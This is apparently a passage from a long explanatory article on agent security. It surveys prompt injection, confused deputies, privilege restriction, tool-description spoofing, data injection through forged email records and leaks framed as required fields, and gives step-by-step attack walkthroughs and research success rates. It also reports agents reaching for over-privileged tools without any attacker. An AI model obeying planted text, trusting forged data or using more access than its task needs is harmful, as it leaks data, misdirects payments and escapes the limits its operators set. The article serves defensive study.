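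Four days after proposing the name, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. He quoted a fellow engineer, glyph, who said that the SQL fix works by correcting a syntax mistake, but "There's no formal syntax for AI like this". In April 2023, Willison added a note to his original post calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing model designs.

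*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sensibly keeps the SQL injection analogy for describing attacks but calls it a poor guide to stopping them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares prompt injection with attacks on databases, command shells and script interpreters, and finds that it differs substantially from SQL injection in what an attacker can achieve and how far the damage can spread. An attacker who takes over an agent can misuse any tool or permission the application has.

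### What systems researchers still take from it

Some researchers still treat the SQL fix as a model for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and other institutions, cites prepared statements and non-executable memory as examples of the separation that agents need. But it describes separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem, and adds "if attainable". Researchers haven't agreed on a precise definition of that separation, and nobody knows whether a useful model could provably maintain it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that relies on the model.

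Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting because in all four, commands and data share one channel. They argue that programmers tried and failed to recognize malicious input, then contained the older attacks by changing the structure of the software. They see no way to build such a structure into the model, so they want a separate program to check the agent's actions.

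This is close to David C's advice, as he also recommends safeguards outside the model. They disagree about what the word "injection" encourages people to do. David C expects it to lead engineers to look for an equivalent of the SQL placeholder, while Narisetty and colleagues think it should lead them to look for a place outside the model to enforce a rule.

### Agents need some of the instructions they find

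A customer's name never needs to run as a command, so a database loses nothing by treating every name as data. But an agent sometimes needs to follow instructions in the text it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent may have to learn from a web page how to use another company's software, or follow a link to the next step of a task. MCP tool descriptions and agent skills exist to give it instructions. Making the agent ignore every instruction outside the user's request would block many attacks, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of its work.

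This makes tool descriptions a harder case than email. Suppose the currency converter's description says that the assistant must request a quotation before converting more than £10,000. This instruction is legitimate, and if the application treats the description as data that must never affect the assistant's actions, large conversions will fail. If it treats the description as an instruction, the converter company has as much influence over the assistant as the importer's own developer, including over payments. The developer wants the company to be able to direct the use of its converter and nothing else. A SQL placeholder can't express that limit because it only separates commands from values.

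Web browsers face a similar problem because websites often load scripts from other companies. A browser can identify where each script came from, the website's owner can list the permitted sources, and the browser can limit an embedded page's access to the rest of the site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that current agents lack equivalents for these protections. Tracing an instruction in the context window to its source is hard, and methods for limiting its influence work only some of the time. An agent also often encounters new instructions halfway through a task, whereas a website's owner chooses the scripts in advance.

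Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave gaps. False information can make an agent pass the wrong argument to a tool even if the agent never treats it as a command. Non-executable memory had a similar gap, because attackers learned to take control of a program by reusing code already in it.

### The old flaw in new software

Agents are also vulnerable to SQL injection in its original form. In the customer lookup, the model only copied a name from an email, and the flaw was in the tool's code. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) finds the same pattern across several classic web attacks, where the model usually passes the attacker's text to a component that is already vulnerable. In one example, someone gave DeepSeek's chatbot encoded text to decode. The decoded text contained a script, and the chat page ran it when it displayed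 the answer.

The remedy in each case is to treat the model's output like anything else a stranger might have typed:

| Where the model's output goes | What can go wrong | Established fix |
|---|---|---|
| A value in a database query | The database reads the value as SQL | Parameterised query |
| A table or database name in a query | The same | List of permitted names |
| A shell command | The shell runs an extra command | Start the program directly and pass its arguments separately |
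| A web page | The browser runs the output as a script | Encode the output as plain text |
| A page template | The server runs the output as template code | Insert the output as a value and never use it as the template |

These fixes work whichever model the developer uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application and tried to make its agent send unauthorized web requests. Their success rate varied substantially across the seven models they tested. Restricting where the application can send requests would apply equally to all seven.

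Many MCP servers still lack such fixes. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) introduces an automated scanner for MCP servers and reports 106 previously unknown flaws that let attacker-controlled input reach a dangerous operation. The scanner confirmed each flaw by carrying out a complete attack through an agent. One was a command injection flaw in a tool for git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Su and Wassermann showed in 2006 that their parse-tree test covers shell commands as well as SQL.

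In research presented in 2026, the security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and described serious flaws in three. The server for the Apache Doris database checked each query but not the database name sent with it, which it then put in front of the query. An attacker could therefore write entire SQL statements in the name field. A placeholder usually can't hold the name of a database, so the natural fix is a list of permitted names. Apache released a patch in December 2025.

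Placeholders are less useful when the model writes the whole query. Anthropic's sample MCP server for the PostgreSQL database let an agent run any read-only query. According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the server put the database into read-only mode before each query but accepted several SQL statements at once. An attacker could end read-only mode with the first statement and delete every table with the next. The developers fixed this by sending the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one SQL statement, and by closing the connection after each call.

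That fix fully restored the read-only rule, but it didn't restrict what the agent could read. An injected instruction might make the model request the whole customer table in a single, valid, read-only query. The database's own permissions can block access to the table, but a query they permit will run whether it serves the user or the attacker. Datadog observes that a traditional application would never let users run their own SQL, while agents often need such open-ended tools.

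Old fixes also help only people who install them. Anthropic corrected the server's code in May 2025 and retired the project the same day, but the published package remained unpatched and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025.

### Using SQL injection to plant a prompt

A flaw in another of Anthropic's sample servers shows how the two kinds of injection can work together. The server connected agents to SQLite, a small and very widely used database, and it built queries by joining strings. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* demonstrates an attack on a customer support system that uses this server:

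1. The attacker fills in the public support form and includes SQL in the message.
2. The server joins the message into its query. The SQL completes the attacker's ticket and adds another one, already marked "open", which contains instructions for an AI agent.
3. A support agent with access to email works through the open tickets and reads the planted one.
4. The agent follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

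The SQL injection lets the attacker set the ticket's status as well as its text. If the company checks new tickets for prompt injection while they are marked "pending", the attacker can avoid that check by giving the planted ticket a different status.

Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic in June 2025. Anthropic replied that the project was out of scope because it was an archived demonstration, and planned no patch. The project's documentation said the code wasn't meant for production use, but developers had made more than 5,000 copies before Anthropic archived it. Nobody knows how many of those run in live systems, and Trend Micro describes no real victims.

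Trend Micro's main recommended fix is a parameterised query. In its sample patch, however, the server still accepts the SQL text from the caller, so the placeholders protect only callers that use them. For other callers, the main barrier is a check that rejects any query containing a semicolon.

With a properly parameterised query, the attacker's message would become the text of one ordinary ticket, and the company's check would have a chance to catch it. If the check missed the planted instructions, the support agent would still read them. An attacker may not even need a flaw in the SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier experiment in which the attacker added a record to a database of job postings, with text telling the model to say there were no jobs. When a user later asked about vacancies, the chatbot could deny there were any. A parameterised query would have stored that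 record exactly as the attacker wrote it.

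## Is a hijacked agent a case of privilege escalation?

In Trend Micro's demonstration, the support agent leaked customer data with tools its company had deliberately given it. The attacker had no access to the data or the tools. Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something one was not authorized to do, so by that definition the attacker had escalated privileges. Security engineers have decades of practice in preventing this.

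In classical privilege escalation, though, a user gains access they were never granted. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two usual forms on shared Unix and Linux machines. In horizontal escalation, a user exploits a bug to reach another user's files. In vertical escalation, the user exploits a bug to gain an administrator's control of the whole machine. A patch can remove the bug in either case. A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, which means it has the same permissions before and after the attack but uses them on behalf of the wrong person.

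### The compiler and the billing file

The term comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Later summaries by the Swiss university EPFL and in lecture slides, UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, fill in the steps:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
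2. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records.
3. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault. A program passes on a request without preserving its origin, so the request appears to come from the program itself.

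Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the debugging output. The compiler writes the statistics with a separate capability of its own. The user can't redirect the output to the billing file because they have no capability for that file. GNU's *confused deputy* attributes the problem to separating designation (naming a thing) from authorization (having permission to use it). A capability joins the two, so the requester supplies the authority along with the request.

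Least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, would have helped less. In EPFL's version, the compiler needed only the statistics file, so a narrower permission would have protected the billing records. In UT Austin's version, updating the billing file was part of the compiler's job, so Tymshare couldn't have removed that permission, and only a capability would have stopped the attack.

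### Why an agent is a confused deputy

The lamp importer's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. When a stranger's email makes it pay the wrong account, the assistant uses its own permission to send money to the account number the stranger supplied.

An engineer could repair the compiler because the user's file name always arrived through one known parameter, so the code could apply the user's permission to that name and the compiler's own permission to everything else. An agent has no such parameter. The account number in a payment call may come from the office manager, an email, a database record or the currency converter's description, and the model's output doesn't reliably show which. Even if the number is right, the model may have decided to pay because of text a stranger wrote.

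For this reason, David C of the NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy, which developers can fix. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

In the worst case for the importer, a stranger can search the firm's email, read the whole customer database and make payments. The £5,000 limit in the system prompt restrains the attacker only if the payment tool also enforces it.

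### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Access control can make that worst case much smaller. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs for the current task and withdrawing them afterwards. Paying Keller doesn't require the customer database, so the application can leave out the database tool, and an injected instruction then can't make the assistant use it.

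The importer also needs the payment tool, just as UT Austin's compiler needed the billing file, so here the developer has to limit the credential itself. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* describes newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that carry an identity and an expiry time. Anyone holding such a token can add restrictions but can't remove them. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in promoting such controls, but cryptography enforces the restrictions regardless of how the model behaves.

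Suppose the application starts with a token that authorises the firm's payments. Before the assistant reads any email, the application narrows the token to a single payment of at most £2,500, made today, to the account the bookkeeper has listed for Keller. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the office manager's request now comes with the authority to pay Keller and nobody else. If an email persuades the assistant to pay a different account, the payment service rejects the call.

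Someone has to choose these restrictions before the assistant has seen the invoice. The office manager knows the supplier but may not know the exact sum, so she has to set a ceiling, and a false invoice could still lead the firm to overpay Keller, up to that ceiling. For a vaguer request, such as "deal with this week's post", she could hardly set any useful restriction in advance.

The payment service also has to check the token on every call, since one check at the start of a session would miss whatever the assistant does after reading a hostile email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system can reach, from action control. Action control also covers which tools the system may use and what it may do with them, and it applies when the system acts.

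The assistant should also have its own identity. If it logs in as the office manager, the bank can't tell its payments from hers, which is the loss of origin that MITRE describes. A separate login lets the bank apply a lower limit to the assistant and lets the firm cut it off without locking her out.

Roles, the most common way companies assign permissions, are too coarse for this. NHIMG, a trade group concerned with the identities of software systems, points out that a role can't separate permission to read customer records from permission to summarize them for one support ticket. A narrower token can restrict the assistant to the customer named in the ticket, but no token controls what the model does with the record once it is in the context window.

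### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C also recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A firm wouldn't give a stranger access to its payment tool, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to the tool either.

An application can enforce this without interpreting the email. It knows which tool returned the text, and it can withdraw the other tools before the model produces its next output. A strict version would affect the importer's assistant as follows:

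| Text the assistant has read | Privileges it keeps | Tools it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The office manager's request | The office manager's | None |
| Keller's email | An outsider's | Email search, customer database, payments |
| A customer record with the customer's own notes | That customer's | Email search, payments, other customers' records |
| The converter's result | The converter company's | Email search, customer database, payments |

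The rule stops the genuine payment as well as the diverted one. The assistant can find Keller's invoice and report the sum, but the office manager then has to make the payment herself or type the details into a new session, so the assistant has saved her little more than a search through her inbox.

Tool descriptions are a harder case for this rule because the converter company's text is in the context window before the office manager types anything. A strict reading would leave the assistant with only that company's privileges from the start, so it couldn't read the firm's email. The developer could avoid this by writing its own description of the converter, which would keep the company's text out of the window until the assistant uses the tool.

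The firm can recover some of the assistant's usefulness by defining a supplier's privileges more generously. Keller is entitled to ask the firm to pay what it owes into Keller's account. If the firm records this as a privilege, the assistant can read Keller's email and still keep a payment tool restricted to paying the listed account, up to a ceiling. Someone who fakes Keller's address could then cause an early or excessive payment to Keller, but couldn't collect the money.

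The rule doesn't protect the assistant's advice. If one of six suppliers plants a passage to push its own invoice to the top of the list, the assistant can repeat that recommendation to the office manager without using any tools. It is also hard to decide when to restore the assistant's privileges, because anything it writes after reading the email may be influenced by the stranger. Information-flow control is meant to track that influence.

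### When every step is permitted

A permission check on every call can miss an attack made up of permitted calls. Chu calls this semantic privilege escalation. An agent makes the calls *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. The effect of each call is authorized, but the compound effect

effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *a*ₙ)

exceeds the intended scope of the authorization. The attack exploits no software flaw, and Chu argues that access control can't see it when it evaluates each call separately.

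Suppose the importer lets its assistant maintain the bookkeeper's list of suppliers. Staff often ask which account the firm has on file, so the assistant has permission to read any record. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so it also has permission to update an account number. An attack could then go like this:

1. The office manager asks the assistant to check Keller's latest invoice against the firm's records.
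2. The assistant finds an email, apparently from Keller, that gives a new account number and asks for the records to match it.
3. The assistant reads Keller's record, which it has permission to do.
4. It changes the account number, which it also has permission to do.
5. A month later, the office manager asks it to pay Keller. The payment tool finds the account on the approved list and sends the money to the attacker.

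The list was a reliable control as long as no email could change it. The firm weakened it by letting an assistant that reads email also edit the list. Removing the assistant's edit permission stops the attack, so ordinary access control still works here if the firm is willing to give up the feature.

To keep the feature, the firm can write a rule about sequences of actions, such as blocking any change to bank details once the assistant has read an outside email. That rule would stop this attack, but it would also stop the assistant from entering Keller's new account when the office manager forwards a genuine notice and asks it to. The tool calls are the same in both cases, and only a check outside the email, such as a phone call to Keller, can show whether the new account number is real.

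*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful chains of harmless-looking actions as a separate threat from confused deputies. The bank-account case involves both, since the assistant uses its authority on a stranger's behalf and spreads the misuse over several calls.

The sequence can also span several sessions. In a hypothetical case from Chu, a customer attaches a document to a support ticket, and the agent saves an instruction from the document to its long-term memory as a fact about refunds. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves that memory in an unrelated session and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session's log looks routine, so a rule that covers one session at a time wouldn't connect them.

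Chu's definition depends on the "intended" scope, which no permission system records. The office manager asked the assistant to check an invoice against the records. Some managers would expect it to correct a mismatch, and others would expect only a report. A database permission can specify whether the assistant may update the account number, but not whether this request called for an update.

Someone can write rules in advance to set the scope, but the rules will cover only the cases that person thought of. A second model can instead judge whether each action fits the request, but that model can also be misled. Task-specific permissions reduce the problem without removing it. A token that allowed the assistant only to read Keller's record would have blocked the update, but someone would first have had to decide that checking an invoice means only reading.

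### Mandatory access control for agents

Ji and colleagues count every hijacked agent as a case of privilege escalation, and their definition doesn't depend on what the agent has permission to do. For a user's request *q*, let *T*_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, including the arguments of each call. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action *τ* such that

*τ* ∉ *T*_q.

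Paying the wrong account is an escalation under this definition, even though the assistant has permission to use the payment tool. But *T*_q comes from what Ji and colleagues call an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right about what the request requires. They acknowledge that *T*_q is often unavailable to a real system in advance.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses fixed rules as an approximation. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change. SEAgent labels each tool by the kind and sensitivity of the action it performs, and labels the tool's results as trusted or unfiltered. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone, with an arrow for each request, call and result. SEAgent checks this graph against its policies before a tool runs.

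After the agent reads unfiltered text from an external source, the most important policy blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes or runs something. Another policy stops the agent from sending email after it has read sensitive personal data. When SEAgent retrieves an old tool result from memory, it also restores that result's place in the graph, so the policies can cover attacks that span sessions.

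Another policy deals with confused deputies in multi-agent systems. In Ji and colleagues' demonstration, a user installs a third-party web-search agent that has no access to the front-door lock. Hidden instructions in the search agent make it ask a trusted agent to open the door, which it does. SEAgent blocks the call when the graph shows a path from an unverified agent to the lock. Ji and colleagues tested this in a single case study because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

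On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, they succeeded between 7.2% and 80.0% of the time without protection, depending on the type of attack, and again never against SEAgent. Checking the policies took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

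These zeros follow from how the main policy works. A typical attack in these benchmarks makes an agent do something sensitive after reading planted text, and SEAgent blocks that sequence regardless of the text's content. The policy as tested would also stop the assistant from paying Keller's invoice, because the assistant reads an outside email and then uses a sensitive tool. SEAgent can match a call's arguments against patterns, which the firm could use to make an exception for accounts on the bookkeeper's list.

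The tests provide little evidence of how often such blocks would occur in practice. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different benchmarks from the ones they used for attacks. There were only two false alarms on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use. In a second version of that test, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, correct calls on tasks with two tools fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, though the average over all tasks fell only from 73.0% to 68.3%. Ji and colleagues didn't enforce the policies in the multi-agent test.

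Both false alarms occurred when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this label would also let an attacker's edit through.

Ji and colleagues also assume that all tools come from a trusted supplier, which leaves tool poisoning out of their study. Suppose the office manager types in Keller's payment details herself, and a poisoned description of the converter makes the assistant change the account number. The assistant never calls the converter, so SEAgent's graph contains only the office manager, the assistant and the payment tool. None of the tested policies matches that path, so SEAgent would allow the payment by default.

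### Too much privilege without an attacker

Ji and colleagues also assume that agents don't exceed their task unless an attacker prompts them to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no attacker present and found that many used more privilege than they needed.

Yang and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud computing. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Any of the six could do the task. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that can also open the user's email and files. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a case as over-privileged if the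 agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open models, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the figures may not describe current agents.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools much more often after errors. It chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but moved to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. An employee whose usual tool had failed twice might do the same, so some of these choices reflect the failures more than a preference for power. Either way, an agent with broad access can do more damage if it makes a mistake or reads a hostile email.

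Training an agent to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents in the system prompt to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, but less so once those tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues had more success training specifically against this behaviour, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities.

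After that training, the agent still chose an unnecessarily broad tool in more than a quarter of scenarios. A developer who leaves out the broad tools doesn't have to rely on the model's choice, but the occasional task that needs more access then has to wait until someone grants it.

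## Can an agent be misled without being given an instruction?

Most of the attacks described so far gave the agent a command, such as reading a private file or paying a different account. A filter can look for commands, and a developer can train a model to ignore them. But an agent also relies on what it reads about its tools, who wrote to it, and the facts of the task. An attacker who falsifies that information may not need a command. The distinction isn't sharp, because some of the attacks below do contain an instruction, worded to look like product copy or a technical requirement.

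### A description that flatters its tool

Context7 and Exa both offer MCP tools that look up current programming documentation. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Exa's description promises the "highest quality" and "freshest context" and strongly encourages the model to use the tool for any programming task. A model may call Exa's tool even when the user asks for Context7 by name. The example involves no theft or hidden code, and much of the wording is ordinary advertising.

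A tool's description can get the tool chosen by making it sound better than its rivals. Ye and colleagues call this implicit tool poisoning, but Li and colleagues use that name for a different attack, in which a poisoned description makes the agent misuse another tool. Preference manipulation is a clearer term for the first attack.

An attacker can use the same effect to spread a malicious copy of a popular tool. The copy does the job the user wanted but also does something harmful. The agent receives only the message the tool returns, so it can't distinguish the copy from the original afterwards.

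Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, treat the wording of such a copy as an optimization problem. Let *b* be the genuine tool's description, *d* the copy's description, *D* the descriptions of all the other tools including *b*, and *q* a request drawn from many phrasings of the same task. The attacker looks for the *d* that maximizes

Pr[agent(*q*, *D* + *d*) chooses *d*], subject to difference(*d*, *b*) ≤ *η*.

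The goal is for the agent to choose the copy as often as possible while the copy's description stays within a small distance *η* of the original's in meaning.

The attacker has no access to the target agent, so the search uses another model as a stand-in. A small language model writes ten versions of the genuine description. The stand-in then chooses among the genuine tool, the copy and several unrelated tools, and the small model rewrites each version based on which ones led the stand-in to choose the copy. The text must also be at least as fluent as the original by a standard statistical measure. One search takes about four and a half minutes.

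Dai and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones. The simplest puts an instruction inside an "important" tag. GAPMA adds advertising phrases using fixed rules. The Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolHijacker both use a language model to improve the text step by step. The first two columns of figures show the share of tests in which the agent chose the malicious tool over the genuine one.

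| Attack | Stand-in model, 10 tools | Four other models, average | Descriptions flagged by a language-model detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Important" tag | 48.2% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| GAPMA | 43.3% | 39.3% | 0.1% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| ToolHijacker | 75.2% | 67.7% | 85.3% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 88.7% | 81.9% | 0% |

An agent that saw no difference between a tool and its copy would pick the copy about half the time, so these rates should be compared with 50%. By that standard, the tag and GAPMA did no better than a plain copy might. A harder test gives clearer evidence that wording matters. When three genuine tools could all do the job, the agent picked the malicious one 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split among the four.

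ToolHijacker's descriptions combine praise with commands such as "ALWAYS SELECT THIS TOOL", which probably explains why the detector caught most of them. People also found them more suspicious. In a study where participants ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6), ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68, the new method's 4.00 and the genuine ones 4.03. The new method isn't entirely free of commands, because eight of its ten starting versions end with a phrase urging the model to choose the tool. Some finished descriptions may keep a milder form of that phrase, such as calling the tool "a reliable choice".

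A fixed rule can't tell whether a tool described as reliable really is, since honest companies describe their tools the same way. But a developer can remove the competition between tools. The developer of the lamp importer's assistant gave it only one currency converter, so a rival can't get its own converter chosen by praising it. If a user asks for a tool by name, the application can offer the model only that tool. Neither approach suits an agent that searches a large public catalogue, because it has to compare descriptions written by strangers to find a tool.

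### Writing the description from the code

Ye and colleagues propose replacing the vendor's description with one generated from the tool's source code. Their program, TRUSTDESC, finds the code that the tool can reach, removes the comments, where an attacker could repeat the description's claims, and shortens long names. A language model then writes a new description, and TRUSTDESC runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claim that fails.

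The researchers tested generated descriptions on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed slightly more tasks with these descriptions than with the originals, and each description cost about 1.3 cents to produce. The researchers also had agents choose between a good tool and a worse version of it. With generated descriptions, agents picked the worse version 14.5% of the time when it lacked two important functions, 18.8% when it lacked one, and 41.6% when it lacked only its security checks. A tool without security checks still does the requested job, so an accurate description of it may look much like the good tool's.

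An attacker can try to influence the generated text by giving parts of the code misleading names. Over 15 rounds of attack, this worked in 44.7% to 67.4% of tests, and the success rate did not rise steadily.

The method needs the source code, and some assurance that the server is running it. The converter company runs its tool on its own machines, so the importer has neither. Code also can't prove every claim. It may show where a converter gets its exchange rates, but not whether those rates are accurate.

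### A forged sender inside an email

Data injection is prompt injection in which the model takes untrusted data for trusted data, such as a sender's identity. Choi and colleagues define it with a small change to their formula for instruction injection. The attacker's text *A* still arrives in the untrusted data *U*, but the model treats it as part of the trusted data *T* instead of the instructions *I*:

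LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

In data injection, the model continues the user's task but uses facts the attacker supplied, whereas in instruction injection it does the attacker's task instead.

Suppose the importer's office manager expects a corrected invoice from Keller. She tells the assistant to pay it and to ignore anything that doesn't come from Keller's own address. An attack could then go like this:

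1. A stranger sends the firm an email that mentions Keller. Partway through the body, the stranger imitates the layout in which the email tool returns messages, so that the email appears to end and another appears to begin. The imitation has Keller's address as its sender and contains an invoice.
2. The assistant searches for "Keller". The email tool returns one message, with the stranger's address in the sender field and all the imitation inside the body field.
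3. The model reads this as two messages, one from the stranger and one from Keller.
4. It ignores the stranger's message, as the office manager asked, and pays the invoice in the other.

The planted text contains no more of a command than any invoice does. The assistant followed the office manager's safeguard, but the sender field it checked was not written by the mail service. The bookkeeper's list of accounts would stop a payment to the stranger, but it wouldn't help if the office manager had only asked what price Keller was now offering, because the assistant would give her the wrong answer.

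Choi and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on real products. In one, a stranger's comment on a software project included a fake reply from the project's maintainer. A user asked for the maintainer's fix, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each ran the command recommended in the fake reply after the user approved it. In another, a shopper's review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same reference number as the page's real "Buy Now" button, and browser agents clicked "Buy Now". The researchers also faked a tool call and its result to make it appear that coding agents had already reviewed malicious code, which led the agents to merge it.

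### Why the punctuation needn't match

The email tool in this example returns its results in JSON, a common data format that puts double quotation marks around each piece of text. If the stranger types a quotation mark in the email, the tool escapes it with a backslash, as a programmer might in SQL, so any JSON parser treats the mark as part of the email's body.

A language model infers the structure from patterns in the text instead of running a parser, so it can mistake an escaped quotation mark in the right surroundings for a real one. Even a loose resemblance can be enough. In tests on GPT-5.2, forged JSON records succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 42.6% with single quotation marks, and 38.8% with dollar signs, none of which a parser would accept as the end of the body.

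The forgery's structure had more effect than its punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that didn't form a proper record. The rates on web page descriptions were 33.3% to 100%, but the attacker could use the real punctuation there because browser agents typically don't escape it.

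Removing every character that might pass for punctuation cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less. It also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the data fell from over 80% to around 70%.

A better approach is to add a random code to each field name, so that "sender" becomes "sender" plus six characters the attacker can't predict. In the same tests, this also reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less, with little loss of accuracy for most models. But when Choi and colleagues tried it on a working agent, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. The typical successful attack added a fake entry to a list that the agent had to process as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account it was adding up. The model included the entry even though its code was wrong.

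### How data injection compares with instruction injection

Choi and colleagues tested a working agent using GPT-5.2 on the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, and between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time across all the defences tested. The researchers' own 108 data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. An input filter left that rate almost unchanged, at 50.0%. The filter had flagged about a third of the instruction injections but none of the data injections.

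A second model that checked whether each action fitted the user's request did little better, at 45.4%. The actions did fit the request, because the agent was doing what the user had asked, but with false data. One system that tracks where data comes from stopped every data injection, but its agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the system.

The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably smaller than these figures suggest. AgentDojo's instruction injections have been public since 2024, so companies may have trained their models to resist them, while the data injections were new. Newer instructions can still work well. In *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model refined each attack over as many as 12 rounds, and between 44.4% and 50.0% of these attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison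 does show that resistance to known instructions doesn't carry over to forged data.

A fixed rule can handle the forged sender better than any of this, because the mail service records who sent each message. The importer's payment tool could require a message number with every invoice payment and retrieve that message directly from the mail service. It would accept the payment only if the message came from the supplier's address and contained the account number and the sum. Checking the message's contents matters because the stranger could copy the message number of a genuine email from Keller into the forgery, much as the fake "Read More" button used a real button's number.

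With this rule in place, a misreading by the model no longer determines whom the system treats as the invoice's sender. The rule depends on the mail service verifying that a message came from the domain it names, which is an established technique. The rule can't detect a thief who has broken into Keller's mailbox and writes from there.

### A leak presented as a required field

An attacker who wants confidential data can word the request like a technical specification. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted address, and asked it to summarize a web page. They varied the phrasing of the page's request for the token. Ten openly worded types of attack, including a direct order and a supposed urgent audit, never made GPT-4o leak the token in 200 trials.

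The researchers then presented the same leak as routine:

| What the page claimed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The token is a signature that proves the summary is intact | 100% | 100% |
| The token is a configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| The destination is part of the trusted site (its address looked similar) | 70% | 100% |
| The token is needed to manage the rate of requests | 10% | 65% |
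| The token is a required login detail | 0% | 85% |

The confidentiality rule had little effect on GPT-4o's behavior, so overriding it does not explain why the disguised attacks worked. When Rahman and Kim removed the rule, the success rate of those attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs, and the openly worded attacks still failed every time. With or without the rule, GPT-4o ignored pages that openly asked for a secret but often followed pages that specified a format.

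GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 trials under a broader rule that forbade signing, encoding, logging or sending the token "in any form". When the rule listed the same actions but omitted "in any form", 48.8% of attacks succeeded. A developer could easily leave out such a phrase without expecting it to matter.

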